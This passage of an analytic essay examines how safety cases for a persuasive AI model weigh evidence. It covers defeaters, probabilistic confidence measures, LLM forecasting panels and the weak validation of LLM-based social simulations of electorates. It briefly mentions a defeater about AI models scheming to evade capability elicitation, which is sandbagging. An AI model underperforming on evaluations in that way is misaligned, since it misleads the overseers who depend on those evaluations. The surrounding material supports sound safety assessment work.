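*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on later work in which three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and on a study in which eight practitioners who write safety cases used the method. The practitioners added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their safety cases. About 5 per cent were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. About 23 per cent of the defeaters in the study were found only by humans, and about 30 per cent only by the model. Viger argues that a mistaken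 suggestion is fairly harmless because it creates false doubt, not false confidence. This is true of a single suggestion, but a long list could still mislead reviewers into thinking the search was thorough.

Industrial experience with the method is favourable but limited. BlackBerry QNX used GSN and a form of probability network for its operating system's safety cases from 2010 to 2016, then turned to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company says the technique appears to make a safety case "more honest", partly because people can question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, but this is its own judgement rather than a measured result.

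A list of doubts is of limited use if nobody can tell where they came from or why someone dismissed them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (June 2026) proposed a standard form for recording each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and arranged them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. One example is a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. Its safety case assumes that the sensors compensate for one another's mistakes, but if they are badly calibrated, combining them makes their shared errors worse. The card records this assumption, the conditions that cause the problem, a remedy that does not work on every drone and the risk that remains.

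A card for the doubt about persuasion in the election case would record who raised it, what they know about voters and what evidence would settle it. It would also list events, such as a new version of M, that should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve further cards from seven systems, but they have not yet studied how other people use them. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors choose, omit or misclassify doubts to make a safety case look robust. The cards would not prevent the move from 2|8 to 4|10, because the developer could fill in a good card for each of the three new doubts. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of failure records and assessment by outsiders.

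### Whether a list of doubts about a society can be complete

Goodenough and colleagues concede that nobody can identify every defeater, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. They ask people writing a safety case to find as many as is reasonable and practicable, and to stop refining a doubt when no further objection seems credible. They write that the possibility of endless doubt disturbs most people who first encounter the method, but that safety cases are always open to revision anyway.

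This answer is more reassuring for a program than for an electorate, because nobody designed an electorate. Even for a program with four sections, one of the doubts Goodenough and colleagues include is that the list of sections may be incomplete. The eight doubts about C2 omit the possibility, included in the confidence argument, that the released version of M may differ from the simulated one.

A method from ecology offers one way to estimate how many doubts are missing. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch and mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could likewise list doubts about C2 separately. If each found eight and six were the same, they would have found ten different doubts, and the estimated total would be 8 × 8 / 6, or about 11, so perhaps one would be missing. But this calculation assumes that the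 teams search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same research will tend to find and miss the same doubts, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Adding a language model to one team would help only partly, since the model also learned from what people have written.

The developer could instead complete the list by adding a catch-all doubt that the simulation leaves out something else that matters. Examining the simulation piece by piece cannot remove this doubt, because nobody knows which piece to examine. Comparing the simulation's overall results with real changes of opinion could reduce it, because a serious omission would probably make the results wrong even if nobody had thought of it. Some doubt would remain, since two errors might cancel out and the next campaign might differ from the one used for comparison. Without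 such a comparison, the developer could remove all eight named doubts and still reach only 8|9, with no evidence about how much the ninth doubt covers.

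## The attempt to put a number on the weight of the evidence

Eliminative argumentation counts doubts without weighing them, whereas probabilities allow a finer measure. The developer could estimate how likely a reassuring simulation would be if C2 were true and if C2 were false, then use the two figures to work out how far E1 should change a reader's mind. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for judging evidence in Assurance 2.0, although they let authors apply it informally, without figures.

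### Support and probability

Evidence can strongly support a claim that remains improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test for a disease that 1 per cent of people have. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the 10 with the disease test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of being ill, or about 9 per cent, which is still nine times the chance before the test. When psychologists ask people for this probability, the average answer is 85 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that people are instead reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis.

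Conversely, a reader may already be 90 per cent sure of C2 because she believes that electorates rarely move by a point in six weeks. If E1 is worthless, she is still 90 per cent sure after reading it. A safety case that reported "90 per cent confidence in C2, given E1" would describe her opinion accurately but would mislead by implying that the simulation had contributed to it.

A confirmation measure avoids this by measuring the change that the evidence makes. Two of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss are:

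Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

P(C) is the probability of the claim before anyone sees the evidence, and P(C|E) is its probability given the evidence. Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares the two. I. J. Good's measure comes from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Because of the logarithm, a score of zero means no support and a negative score means evidence against the claim. For the disease test, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.1 = 10, which gives a score of 1 with logarithms to base 10. The evidence multiplies the odds of the claim, P / (1 − P), by the likelihood ratio.

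Experts seldom know whether they believe something to degree 0.85 or 0.9, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking them for words and converting the words into numbers. They call the scale "five-level", although it has six entries:

| Expert's answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 |
| Very confident | 0.99 |
| Confident | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0.5 |
| Surprised (if this is true) | 0.1 |
| Very surprised | 0.01 |

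If evidence moves an expert from neutral to confident, it scores log (0.9 / 0.5) = 0.26 on Keynes's measure. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm", which seems harsh, since even conclusive evidence could score only log (1 / 0.5) = 0.30 for an expert who starts at neutral. The same change scores 0.95 on Good's measure, which has no upper limit. The two measures can also rank evidence differently. A move from confident to very confident scores 1.04 on Good's measure, more than the move from neutral to confident, but only 0.04 on Keynes's.

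Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge such disagreements but expect the measures to agree when the evidence strongly supports a claim, as it should in a safety case. They see value in using several measures, because each requires a different judgement. To apply Good's measure, an expert has to ask what the evidence would look like if the claim were false, which people defending a safety case may not do unprompted. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any particular score a rigid test.

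The score has to concern the useful claim, C2, not the measured claim, C1. Bloomfield and Rushby show why with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which is red. But an ace is no more likely to be red than any other card. Similarly, E1 leaves almost no doubt about C1 but may still be irrelevant to C2.

### The likelihood ratio of the election simulation

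The following calculation for E1 is original, and its inputs are invented. It treats the whole simulation report as one piece of evidence and calls the result "reassuring" if the 95th percentile of the simulated shift is below 1 point. Let v be the probability that the model is valid, meaning that it tracks the electorate well enough for this purpose. Treating validity as all or nothing is a simplification. The other inputs are:

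- A valid model gives a reassuring result with probability 0.9 if C2 is true and 0.1 if C2 is false.
- An invalid model gives a reassuring result with probability q, whether C2 is true or false.

The likelihood ratio is then:

[0.9v + q(1 − v)] / [0.1v + q(1 − v)]

With q = 0.5, the results are:

| v | Likelihood ratio | Good's measure | Probability of C2 for a reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
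| 1 | 9 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.37 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

A model that would be good evidence if everyone trusted it becomes weak evidence when there is only an even chance that it is valid. A reader who starts at 90 per cent confidence and puts v at 0.2 would end at 93 per cent, but she held almost all of that confidence before seeing the evidence.

The ratio also depends on q. If the agents barely respond to persuasion, the simulated shift will be small however dangerous M is, so q will be close to 1. With q = 0.9 and v = 0.5, the ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.8. With q = 0.1 it rises to 5, because invalid models would then seldom produce a reassuring result, and such a result would itself be evidence that the model is valid.

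Now suppose the developer perfects everything about the simulation except its claim to be valid. If valid, the model always gives a reassuring result when C2 is true and never when C2 is false. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.1 with 0 in the formula gives the highest ratio that the simulation can reach:

[v + q(1 − v)] / [q(1 − v)] = 1 + v / [(1 − v)q]

With q = 0.5, this ceiling is 3 when v is 0.5 and 1.5 when v is 0.2. Making a neutral reader confident of C2 takes a ratio of 9, and therefore a v of at least 0.8. Making the same reader very confident takes a ratio of 99 and a v of at least 0.98. The developer therefore has to be nearly as sure of the model as it wants the reader to be of C2.

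More runs of the same model cannot raise the ratio above the ceiling. The ratios from separate batches of 100 runs cannot be multiplied as if each batch were fresh evidence, which for ten batches at 2.33 each would give nearly 4,800, because all the batches use the same LLM, voter descriptions and network. If the agents are too hard to persuade in one batch, they will be too hard to persuade in all of them. Further runs reduce random scatter, which may bring the 0.9 and 0.1 closer to 1 and 0, but they have no effect on v. They also don't drive q towards zero, because an invalid model that gives a reassuring result once will usually do so again. Bloomfield and Rushby's general advice is to look for further evidence that would be surprising given the evidence already in hand, and a repeat result from the same program would not be surprising.

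The formula also assumes that v is the same whether C2 is true or false, which may overstate the weight of the evidence. C2 is perhaps most likely to be false if M persuades people in a way nobody foresaw, and a model built on what researchers foresaw would then probably be invalid too. If v is 0.5 when C2 is true but 0.2 when C2 is false, the ratio drops from 2.33 to 0.70 / 0.42 = 1.67.

The ratio can fall further if q also depends on C2. A model that omits whatever makes M dangerous is especially likely to give a reassuring result when M is dangerous. If q is 0.9 when C2 is false and 0.5 when C2 is true, with v as before, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.74 = 0.95, and the reassuring result counts slightly against C2. The dependence of v on C2 could also favour the developer, since modellers might find large shifts easier to reproduce than small ones. If v were 0.8 when C2 is false and 0.5 when it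 is true, with q back at 0.5 in both cases, the ratio would rise to 3.9. The developer has little basis for choosing among these figures.

### Passing confidence up the argument

After judging each piece of evidence, an author must work out how confident to be in the claims above it. Here Bloomfield and Rushby switch from confirmation measures back to the ordinary probability P(C|E), and they offer two rules for combining the probabilities of several claims. Suppose a light needs only a working bulb and working wiring, and an electrician is 95 per cent confident that the bulb works and 80 per cent confident that the wiring does.

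- Under the product rule, the electrician multiplies the two figures. Confidence in the light is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.
- Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the electrician adds up the doubts, 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and subtracts the total from 1. Confidence in the light is at least 0.75.

The product rule is right if the two claims are independent, or if the electrician judged the wiring assuming that the bulb works. The sum-of-doubts rule needs neither condition because it is calculated for the worst case, in which the two faults never occur together and so the most lights fail. The rules give similar answers when the doubts are small, but differ more as the doubts grow or more claims are added.

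Neither rule properly applies to C2, because the argument for C2 is not sound. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's strict approach, a claim with an unresolved defeater gets zero confidence, and either rule then gives zero confidence to everything that depends on that claim. Their software also lets the user keep the claim's calculated figure or choose a value between that figure and zero. Confidence in C2 might therefore appear as 0 or as 70 per cent, depending on a software setting that is unrelated to voters.

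Sound arguments can also receive low confidence, because small doubts accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an argument with four levels, in which every step rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, giving 256 premises at the bottom. If each premise deserves 99 per cent confidence, the product rule leaves less than 10 per cent for the top claim, and the sum-of-doubts rule leaves none. They also point out that deleting a whole branch of the argument, including its evidence, perversely raises the calculated confidence in the top claim.

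They answer that the author cannot just delete a branch, because the remaining subclaims would no longer guarantee the claim above them. The author would have to repair the argument and reassess the evidence, and could adjust the calculated figures by hand where a step has an especially strong justification. This is reasonable advice for a careful author, but the final number then depends on judgements that the rules do not supply. Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to decide whether a case is good enough by assessing it as a whole.

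### The record of quantified confidence

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations, but these calculations have a poor record. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each claim depends on others. Five used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related method, in which an assessor can state ignorance separately from disbelief. Two used other techniques. Graydon and Holloway recalculated the proponents' published worked examples with altered inputs and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

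Graydon and Holloway also wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents seldom ran controlled experiments or checked their methods against historical cases. They usually offered one example in which the calculation gave a sensible answer, which is weak evidence if a small change to the example gives an implausible one.

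Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the 12 methods failed because each combined checking whether an argument was sound with measuring confidence in it. Assurance 2.0 separates the two. The explanation is plausible, but as of 2024 they had not yet tried their own rules on Graydon and Holloway's examples. The deleted branch suggests that separating the two does not remove every odd result.

Practitioners are sceptical too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports structured interviews in which other researchers asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give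 useful opinions on the probabilities involved. The interviews suggest that a regulator might not believe a figure such as "97 per cent" at the top of a safety case, although 19 interviews cannot show that the methods are inaccurate.

### A trial on a cyber misuse case

Barrett and colleagues, in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, then tried Assurance 2.0 on frontier AI. They expanded a fragment of a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The fragment's top claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. Three subclaims supported it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another day.

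The calculation needed seven probabilities, one for the evidence under each subclaim and four for side-claims. Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9. The product rule gave 17 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. For either rule to give 95 per cent, all seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3 per cent, and the calculation covered only a small part of a much larger case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about the future, such as whether executives under commercial pressure would shut down a profitable system.

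The rules cause part of the problem. The three subclaims are not independent, since the same team and budget might support all of them. A more thorough author who writes down more premises also gets a lower score. Barrett and colleagues suggest that arguments with several independent lines of support for one claim might do better. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

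#### A panel of simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues tried to get the inputs from language models, using the Delphi method. In this method, a panel of experts gives estimates separately, sees a summary of everyone's answers and revises its estimates over several rounds. Here the panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 assigned roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process stopped once the standard deviation of the estimates was below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

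They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and all had since been settled. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than those of the site's human users and, on these questions, better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happen. The test compares forecasts with real outcomes, but it is limited because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling which events will happen.

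Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them a 62 to 73 per cent chance of being justified, including the concern that serious attacks may go undisclosed. It gave only 19 per cent to the eighth, the concern that models might scheme to get around the training meant to bring out their abilities. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they count as an advantage over human experts.

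This consistency has the same weakness as the repeated runs behind E1. Fifty copies of one model share its training and its blind spots, even when they are assigned different job titles, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. The success on Metaculus came on questions that had definite answers by a fixed date, and it may not carry over to a claim like "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure", which has no such answer. If the election developer asked such a panel for v, it would be using one simulated population to justify relying on another. Barrett and colleagues propose mixing human experts with the models, which would help if the humans had relevant knowledge that the models lacked.

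#### Which doubts to tackle first

Their proposal for the order in which to resolve defeaters is more immediately useful. Developers should begin with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come doubts that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved justified, because such changes can make other work obsolete. The remaining doubts get a score:

score = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

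Each term can also have a weight. In the paper's example, the concern that attacks might go undetected for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The concern that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure scores lower, at (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should investigate the undetected attacks first.

The score is flawed because it adds probability and gain, so a doubt that is probably justified but makes no difference can rank first. A doubt with a probability of 0.9, no gain and an effort of 0.3 would score 3. Barrett and colleagues notice that the probabilities outweigh the gains in their example and recommend testing other weights, but multiplying the two terms would fix the problem more directly.

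The first two steps do not depend on the score, and they would have changed the developer's plan in the election case. The developer began with the doubts about prompt wording and networks because reruns take few resources. Another doubt, that nobody has fitted the agents' response to persuasion to human data, is an objection to the inference from C1 to C2. If it proved justified, the developer might have to rebuild the simulation and repeat every rerun. Barrett and colleagues' order would therefore put the experiment with people first.

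They also propose adding a fourth category, "contextual doubt", to Bloomfield and Rushby's residual doubts about logic, evidence and individual steps. It covers outside conditions the developer does not control, which would include nearly everything about an electorate. For executives deciding on a release, they recommend a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of expert agreement and the numerical confidence. In their sample chart the numerical confidence is low, and they think an executive would be right to ask why.

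### Comparison and absolute judgement

Defenders of quantification can accept most of these criticisms because they claim less for the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the absolute values "carry little significance" and that their purpose is to compare arguments for the same system or parts of one argument. According to the slides *Confidence Measures*, from the project that developed the Assurance 2.0 software, assessors use probabilistic doubt to keep track of an argument's weak and strong parts, not as a basis for overall decisions. If the rules understate confidence to a similar degree everywhere, a comparison may still be valid even though both figures are wrong.

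The calculation for E1 can be used in this way. Suppose the developer starts with v = 0.5 and q = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 2.33, and has money for one improvement. Unlimited further runs could raise the ratio to 3 at most. An experiment with human participants that went well enough to raise v to 0.8 would raise the ratio to 4.6, even without more runs. The experiment is the better choice if q is above about 0.2, and further runs are better if q is below that. Bad inputs could therefore still lead to the wrong choice, but the developer can choose sensibly without exact values.

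Unlike such a comparison, a decision to release M depends on the size of v, because someone has to judge whether the support for C2 is sufficient. With q at 0.5, a developer who puts v at 0.9 can claim that a perfected simulation would have a ratio of up to 19, while a critic who puts v at 0.2 allows at most 1.5, and neither can cite a measurement of v.

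## The view that an unvalidated social simulation should not support predictions

The developer and the critic could narrow their dispute over v by comparing the simulation with real voters. According to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), researchers who build LLM-simulated populations seldom make comparisons that would settle such a question. Some critics conclude that these simulations should not yet support predictions about real people. If their conclusion extends to safety cases, the developer should stop using E1 to support C2, whatever value of v it prefers.

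### How researchers have checked their simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 for studies in which several LLM-driven agents interact as a model of human behaviour. They found 35, on subjects ranging from shopping and fake news to epidemics and war, and recorded how each study's researchers had checked their model:

| Method of checking | Studies using it as a main method | Studies using it as a supporting method |
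|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts, paid online workers or LLMs | 12 | 2 |
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Informal comparison with other models | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Statistical comparison with other models | 1 | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Some studies had more than one main method, so the first column adds up to more than 35. Larooij and Törnberg classify the first three methods as subjective because they depend on someone's impression that the simulation resembles real life. Fifteen studies used only these methods, and 22 relied mainly on them.

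The review first appeared in April 2025 as a harsher preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* The journal version gives the field some credit because about half of the studies objectively compared their models with outside evidence, which work on older agent-based models often failed to do, but it finds that even these studies rarely showed that a model was accurate enough for its purpose. One person classified all 35 studies, so a few counts could be wrong, and the review does not cover work published after its search. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 74 studies, still calls validation a central bottleneck.

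Judges in the first row mostly rated whether the agents were believable. Some researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, which is circular because GPT-4 is also an LLM and LLMs tend to favour their own output. Human judges are not much better, since untrained people struggle to tell AI text from human text. In statistical comparisons, LLM agents write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do.

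Even if simulated people wrote exactly like real ones, that would be little evidence that the simulation predicts behaviour correctly. Suppose a researcher simulates a social media platform to learn how a new feed algorithm affects users' behaviour, and checks that the simulated posts read like real ones. The algorithm's effect depends on who reacts to whom, and when. Larooij and Törnberg argue that the check is therefore irrelevant to the question unless the algorithm itself responds to writing style. The same applies to E1. A simulated 45-year-old nurse might explain her vote convincingly but change her mind half as often as a real nurse would.

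Taillandier and colleagues call this mistake the "Fluency Fallacy". They propose that reviewers judge agents by records of what they did, with their explanations removed. A reviewer of E1 would then see how each agent intended to vote each week, but not the reasons it gave.

Studies most often rely mainly on resemblance to known social patterns to validate a simulation, but this method has a different weakness. LLMs are trained on social science literature, so a simulated echo chamber may repeat published findings rather than result from the agents' interactions. This could falsely reassure the election developer. Political scientists have often found that campaign contact changes few votes in general elections. An LLM that has learned this may simulate voters who hardly change their minds, even if M is more persuasive than any past campaign.

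Larooij and Törnberg ask for checks that test the model for its intended purpose, use evidence from people and cover several runs. E1 meets only the last requirement. It used 100 runs, while most of the 35 studies relied on one, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that each run of a small simulation cost $5 with a cheap model in June 2025 and would cost $100 with a more capable one. They also estimate that a modest exploration of two settings would need 1,000 runs. They put the total with the more capable model at half a million dollars, although 1,000 runs at $100 come to $100,000.

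### Whether simulated people answer as real people do

The review excludes simulations whose agents do not interact, and these have produced some of the most encouraging results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and built an LLM agent from each interview. On a standard social survey, the agents matched their interviewees' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the interviewees matched their own answers two weeks later.

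Another favourable study comes closer to what E1 needs, because it concerns changes in people's responses and not only their existing opinions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each version of the materials. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about, so memorised results do not explain the success. Critics who say that LLMs contain no information about how people react to messages have to account for this evidence.

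A high correlation does not settle C2, because correlation ignores scale. If four messages moved people by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and moved agents by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the correlation would be 1. A developer could safely use such agents to identify the most persuasive message, but real voters would move twice as far as the agents, which is more than enough to make C2 false. The experiments also measured people's immediate responses to survey materials, whereas E1 covers six weeks of conversation.

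Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported more mixed results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built LLM "twins" from detailed data about individual Americans and compared the twins with those people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture differences between people but did not noticeably improve predictions of the population average. These findings are partly compatible with the 85 per cent result, because an agent can match many people's answers by giving the most common one, but its answers correlate with theirs only if it captures how people differ.

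In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as different Americans and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a national election survey, but the ratings again varied too little. Small changes in the prompt altered the distribution of answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. A simulation validated in spring might therefore behave differently by autumn if the provider had updated the LLM.

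*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, a 2026 position paper, describes the narrow spread as the LLM acting as an "average persona" and argues that it limits what such simulations can show about societies, where differences between people matter. According to Taillandier and colleagues, the effect is strongest when the prompt gives only a few demographic labels, and worse for groups who appear less often in English-language text, such as traditional rural communities. Training that makes chatbots agreeable narrows the range further and suppresses partisan conflict, a serious omission in a simulated election. Pushing the agents hard to be distinctive tends to produce caricatures.

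Direct comparisons of how agents and people respond to influence are rarer. In a simulation of Reddit that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, agents followed the first like or dislike on a comment more strongly than people do. Like Shanghai AI Lab's results, this suggests that E1 overstates the danger, but Liu and colleagues' retrained LLMs show that E1 could also understate it.

### From single answers to whole populations

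Even if each agent answered exactly like a person, the simulated population might not behave like a society. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) illustrates this with an example that also works for voters. In a group of 100 people, each will switch to a new candidate once enough others have. The first needs no others to switch, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. The first person's switch prompts the second's, and eventually all 100 switch. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first switches.

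A simulation could therefore be right about 99 of the 100 people and still predict one switch when the true number is 100. If it used an "average persona", giving every agent the average threshold of about 50, nobody would switch, and the modeller would wrongly report that the electorate was stable. Thresholds in real electorates are not so evenly spaced, and errors about individuals can also cancel out. But the example shows the effect of the same combination that the tests found, an accurate average with too little variation.

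Taillandier and colleagues call the general problem the "Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap". Flaws in the LLM become flaws in the agents' behaviour, which then spread as the agents talk and remember what others said. The error in the overall result may stay in proportion to the original flaw, or it may grow much faster. A third possibility is that the agents drift towards the LLM's own default opinions. To detect this, Taillandier and colleagues propose tracking how much the agents' opinions vary:

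homogenisation at time t = 1 − (variance at time t / variance at the start)

If the variance of the agents' opinions fell from 400 to 100 over six simulated weeks, the index would be 0.75. That would be a warning, but not proof, because real people who talk to one another may also come to agree.

Drift towards a default is particularly hard to notice because every run drifts to the same place, so close agreement among E1's 100 runs would not be evidence of accuracy. Taillandier and colleagues offer these ideas as proposals for experiments and have not measured how often each kind of error occurs.

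They also propose a test of whether the agents' interactions affect the population result. The modeller replaces the LLM agents with simple ones that make the same choices at the same average rates but ignore one another. If the result is the same, the conversations do not explain it. For E1, that would mean that simulating 10,000 voters added nothing to the earlier three-factor multiplication.

### Robustness audits

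Some faults in a simulation show up without data from people, because the result changes when it should not. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested two simulations for such faults in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), running each version 30 times.

The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, both instructed to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote these instructions as prose, a bulleted list or a table. The cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with prose. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude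 Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Describing the choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, also increased cooperation. Changing how the prompt presented the history of earlier rounds made little difference. A modeller could hardly have predicted that the layout of the instructions would matter so much more than the layout of the history.

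The second simulation had 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, who posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions between agents on the same side. Making the agents' contacts modestly more like-minded raised this share from 46 to 54 per cent, which changed the result from mostly mixed to mostly like-minded conversation. Showing each agent ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54 to 57 per cent. Changing how often agents were active or how far back they remembered had no significant effect.

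These results are weaker evidence of fragility than those from the game. Real networks also differ in how like-minded people's contacts are, so a good simulation should respond to that, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. In the game, however, switching between a list and a paragraph changes nothing about the two players' situation. The game is very different from an election, so a large effect there does not imply a large one in E1, but it gives the election developer a reason to check for the same fault and a better idea of how to do so. The fifty rewordings proposed earlier would miss it if they were all paragraphs of prose, and reruns with a single LLM could miss it if that LLM were as stable as DeepSeek-V3.2.

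Ye and colleagues provide a taxonomy for such checks, called TRAILS. It separates choices that change the simulation itself, such as the LLM, the network or the rules for who speaks to whom, from choices that change only how the same situation is presented to the LLM, such as formatting or the order of instructions. Researchers use an accompanying "audit card" to state their claim, decide which changes ought to matter to it, set in advance the criteria for whether it holds up, report the results and limit the claim accordingly. The possible verdicts are robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive.

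Stronger claims require more of this work. A researcher who only wants to suggest a hypothesis must show that the pattern is not peculiar to one prompt, random seed or model. Claims about why something happens need wider checks, and claims that guide policy need the widest. C2 is a policy claim, but the developer has varied only the random seed, so E1 should be judged "inconclusive".

Even a perfect audit result would not validate E1. Agents that ignored every message would show no shift under any wording, network or LLM, so the claim that M is harmless would count as robust. Ye and colleagues present robustness as an addition to realism and accept that claims that survive an audit may still be weaker than evidence from people. An audit can therefore rule out a simulation but can't validate it, so it makes sense to run one before an expensive comparison with real voters.

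### From scientific conclusions to safety cases

None of these critics writes about safety cases, and they disagree about what simulations can do. Larooij and Törnberg say that LLM-based simulations currently appear to contribute neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings to social science, but they do not say that validation is impossible. Ye and colleagues reject limiting simulations to generating hypotheses, and they would allow policy claims that have been checked enough. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, goes further, reporting an emerging consensus that LLMs may never be good substitutes for people when researchers want to learn something new about human behaviour. This is one writer's impression of expert opinion, though, and the writer also thinks a rigorous method for such simulations is worth working out.

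Taillandier and colleagues come closest to a rule that would exclude E1. They consider LLM agents valuable in training games, defensible for exploration under certain conditions, and usable for explanation only inside a model with explicit rules and strong checks. They argue that the method cannot currently guarantee precise numerical predictions from ordinary LLM agents, including election forecasts, but leave open whether this limit is permanent.

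Applying such conclusions to a safety case takes a further argument, because scientists and developers have different aims. A scientist can withhold judgement until better evidence arrives, but a developer has to decide by some date whether to release M, and might reasonably say that a poor estimate is better than none. However, the developer has safe options in the meantime, such as delaying the release or restricting access. Under the usual rule that a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues otherwise, a lack of good evidence is a reason to take one of them. Mistakes are also harder to correct in a safety case than in a scientific paper, because other researchers can refute the paper but nobody can rerun an election that the model has influenced.

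A better objection is that C2 only sets an upper limit of 1 point on the shift, and an upper limit can be right even if the estimate behind it is poor. If the simulation had given a shift of 0.01 points, C2 would fail only if real voters were at least 100 times as easy to persuade as the agents. The critics' warnings about precise prediction do not automatically apply to such a claim.

But a wide margin is reassuring only if we know something about how large the error could be, and unresponsive agents would also produce a wide margin. E1's margin is narrow in any case.

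The developer could also object that the critics demand too much understanding. Social scientists want to know why opinions change, but a safety case needs only accurate predictions. A simulation that had reliably predicted the results of real campaigns would be useful even if nobody could explain how it worked. This seems correct, and it means that a safety case can do without some of what Larooij and Törnberg ask for. But E1 has neither a record of predictions nor a trusted mechanism, so the developer has no basis for estimating how wrong the simulation might be. The critics' conclusion therefore applies to E1, though for a narrower reason than some of them give.

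### Exploring without predicting

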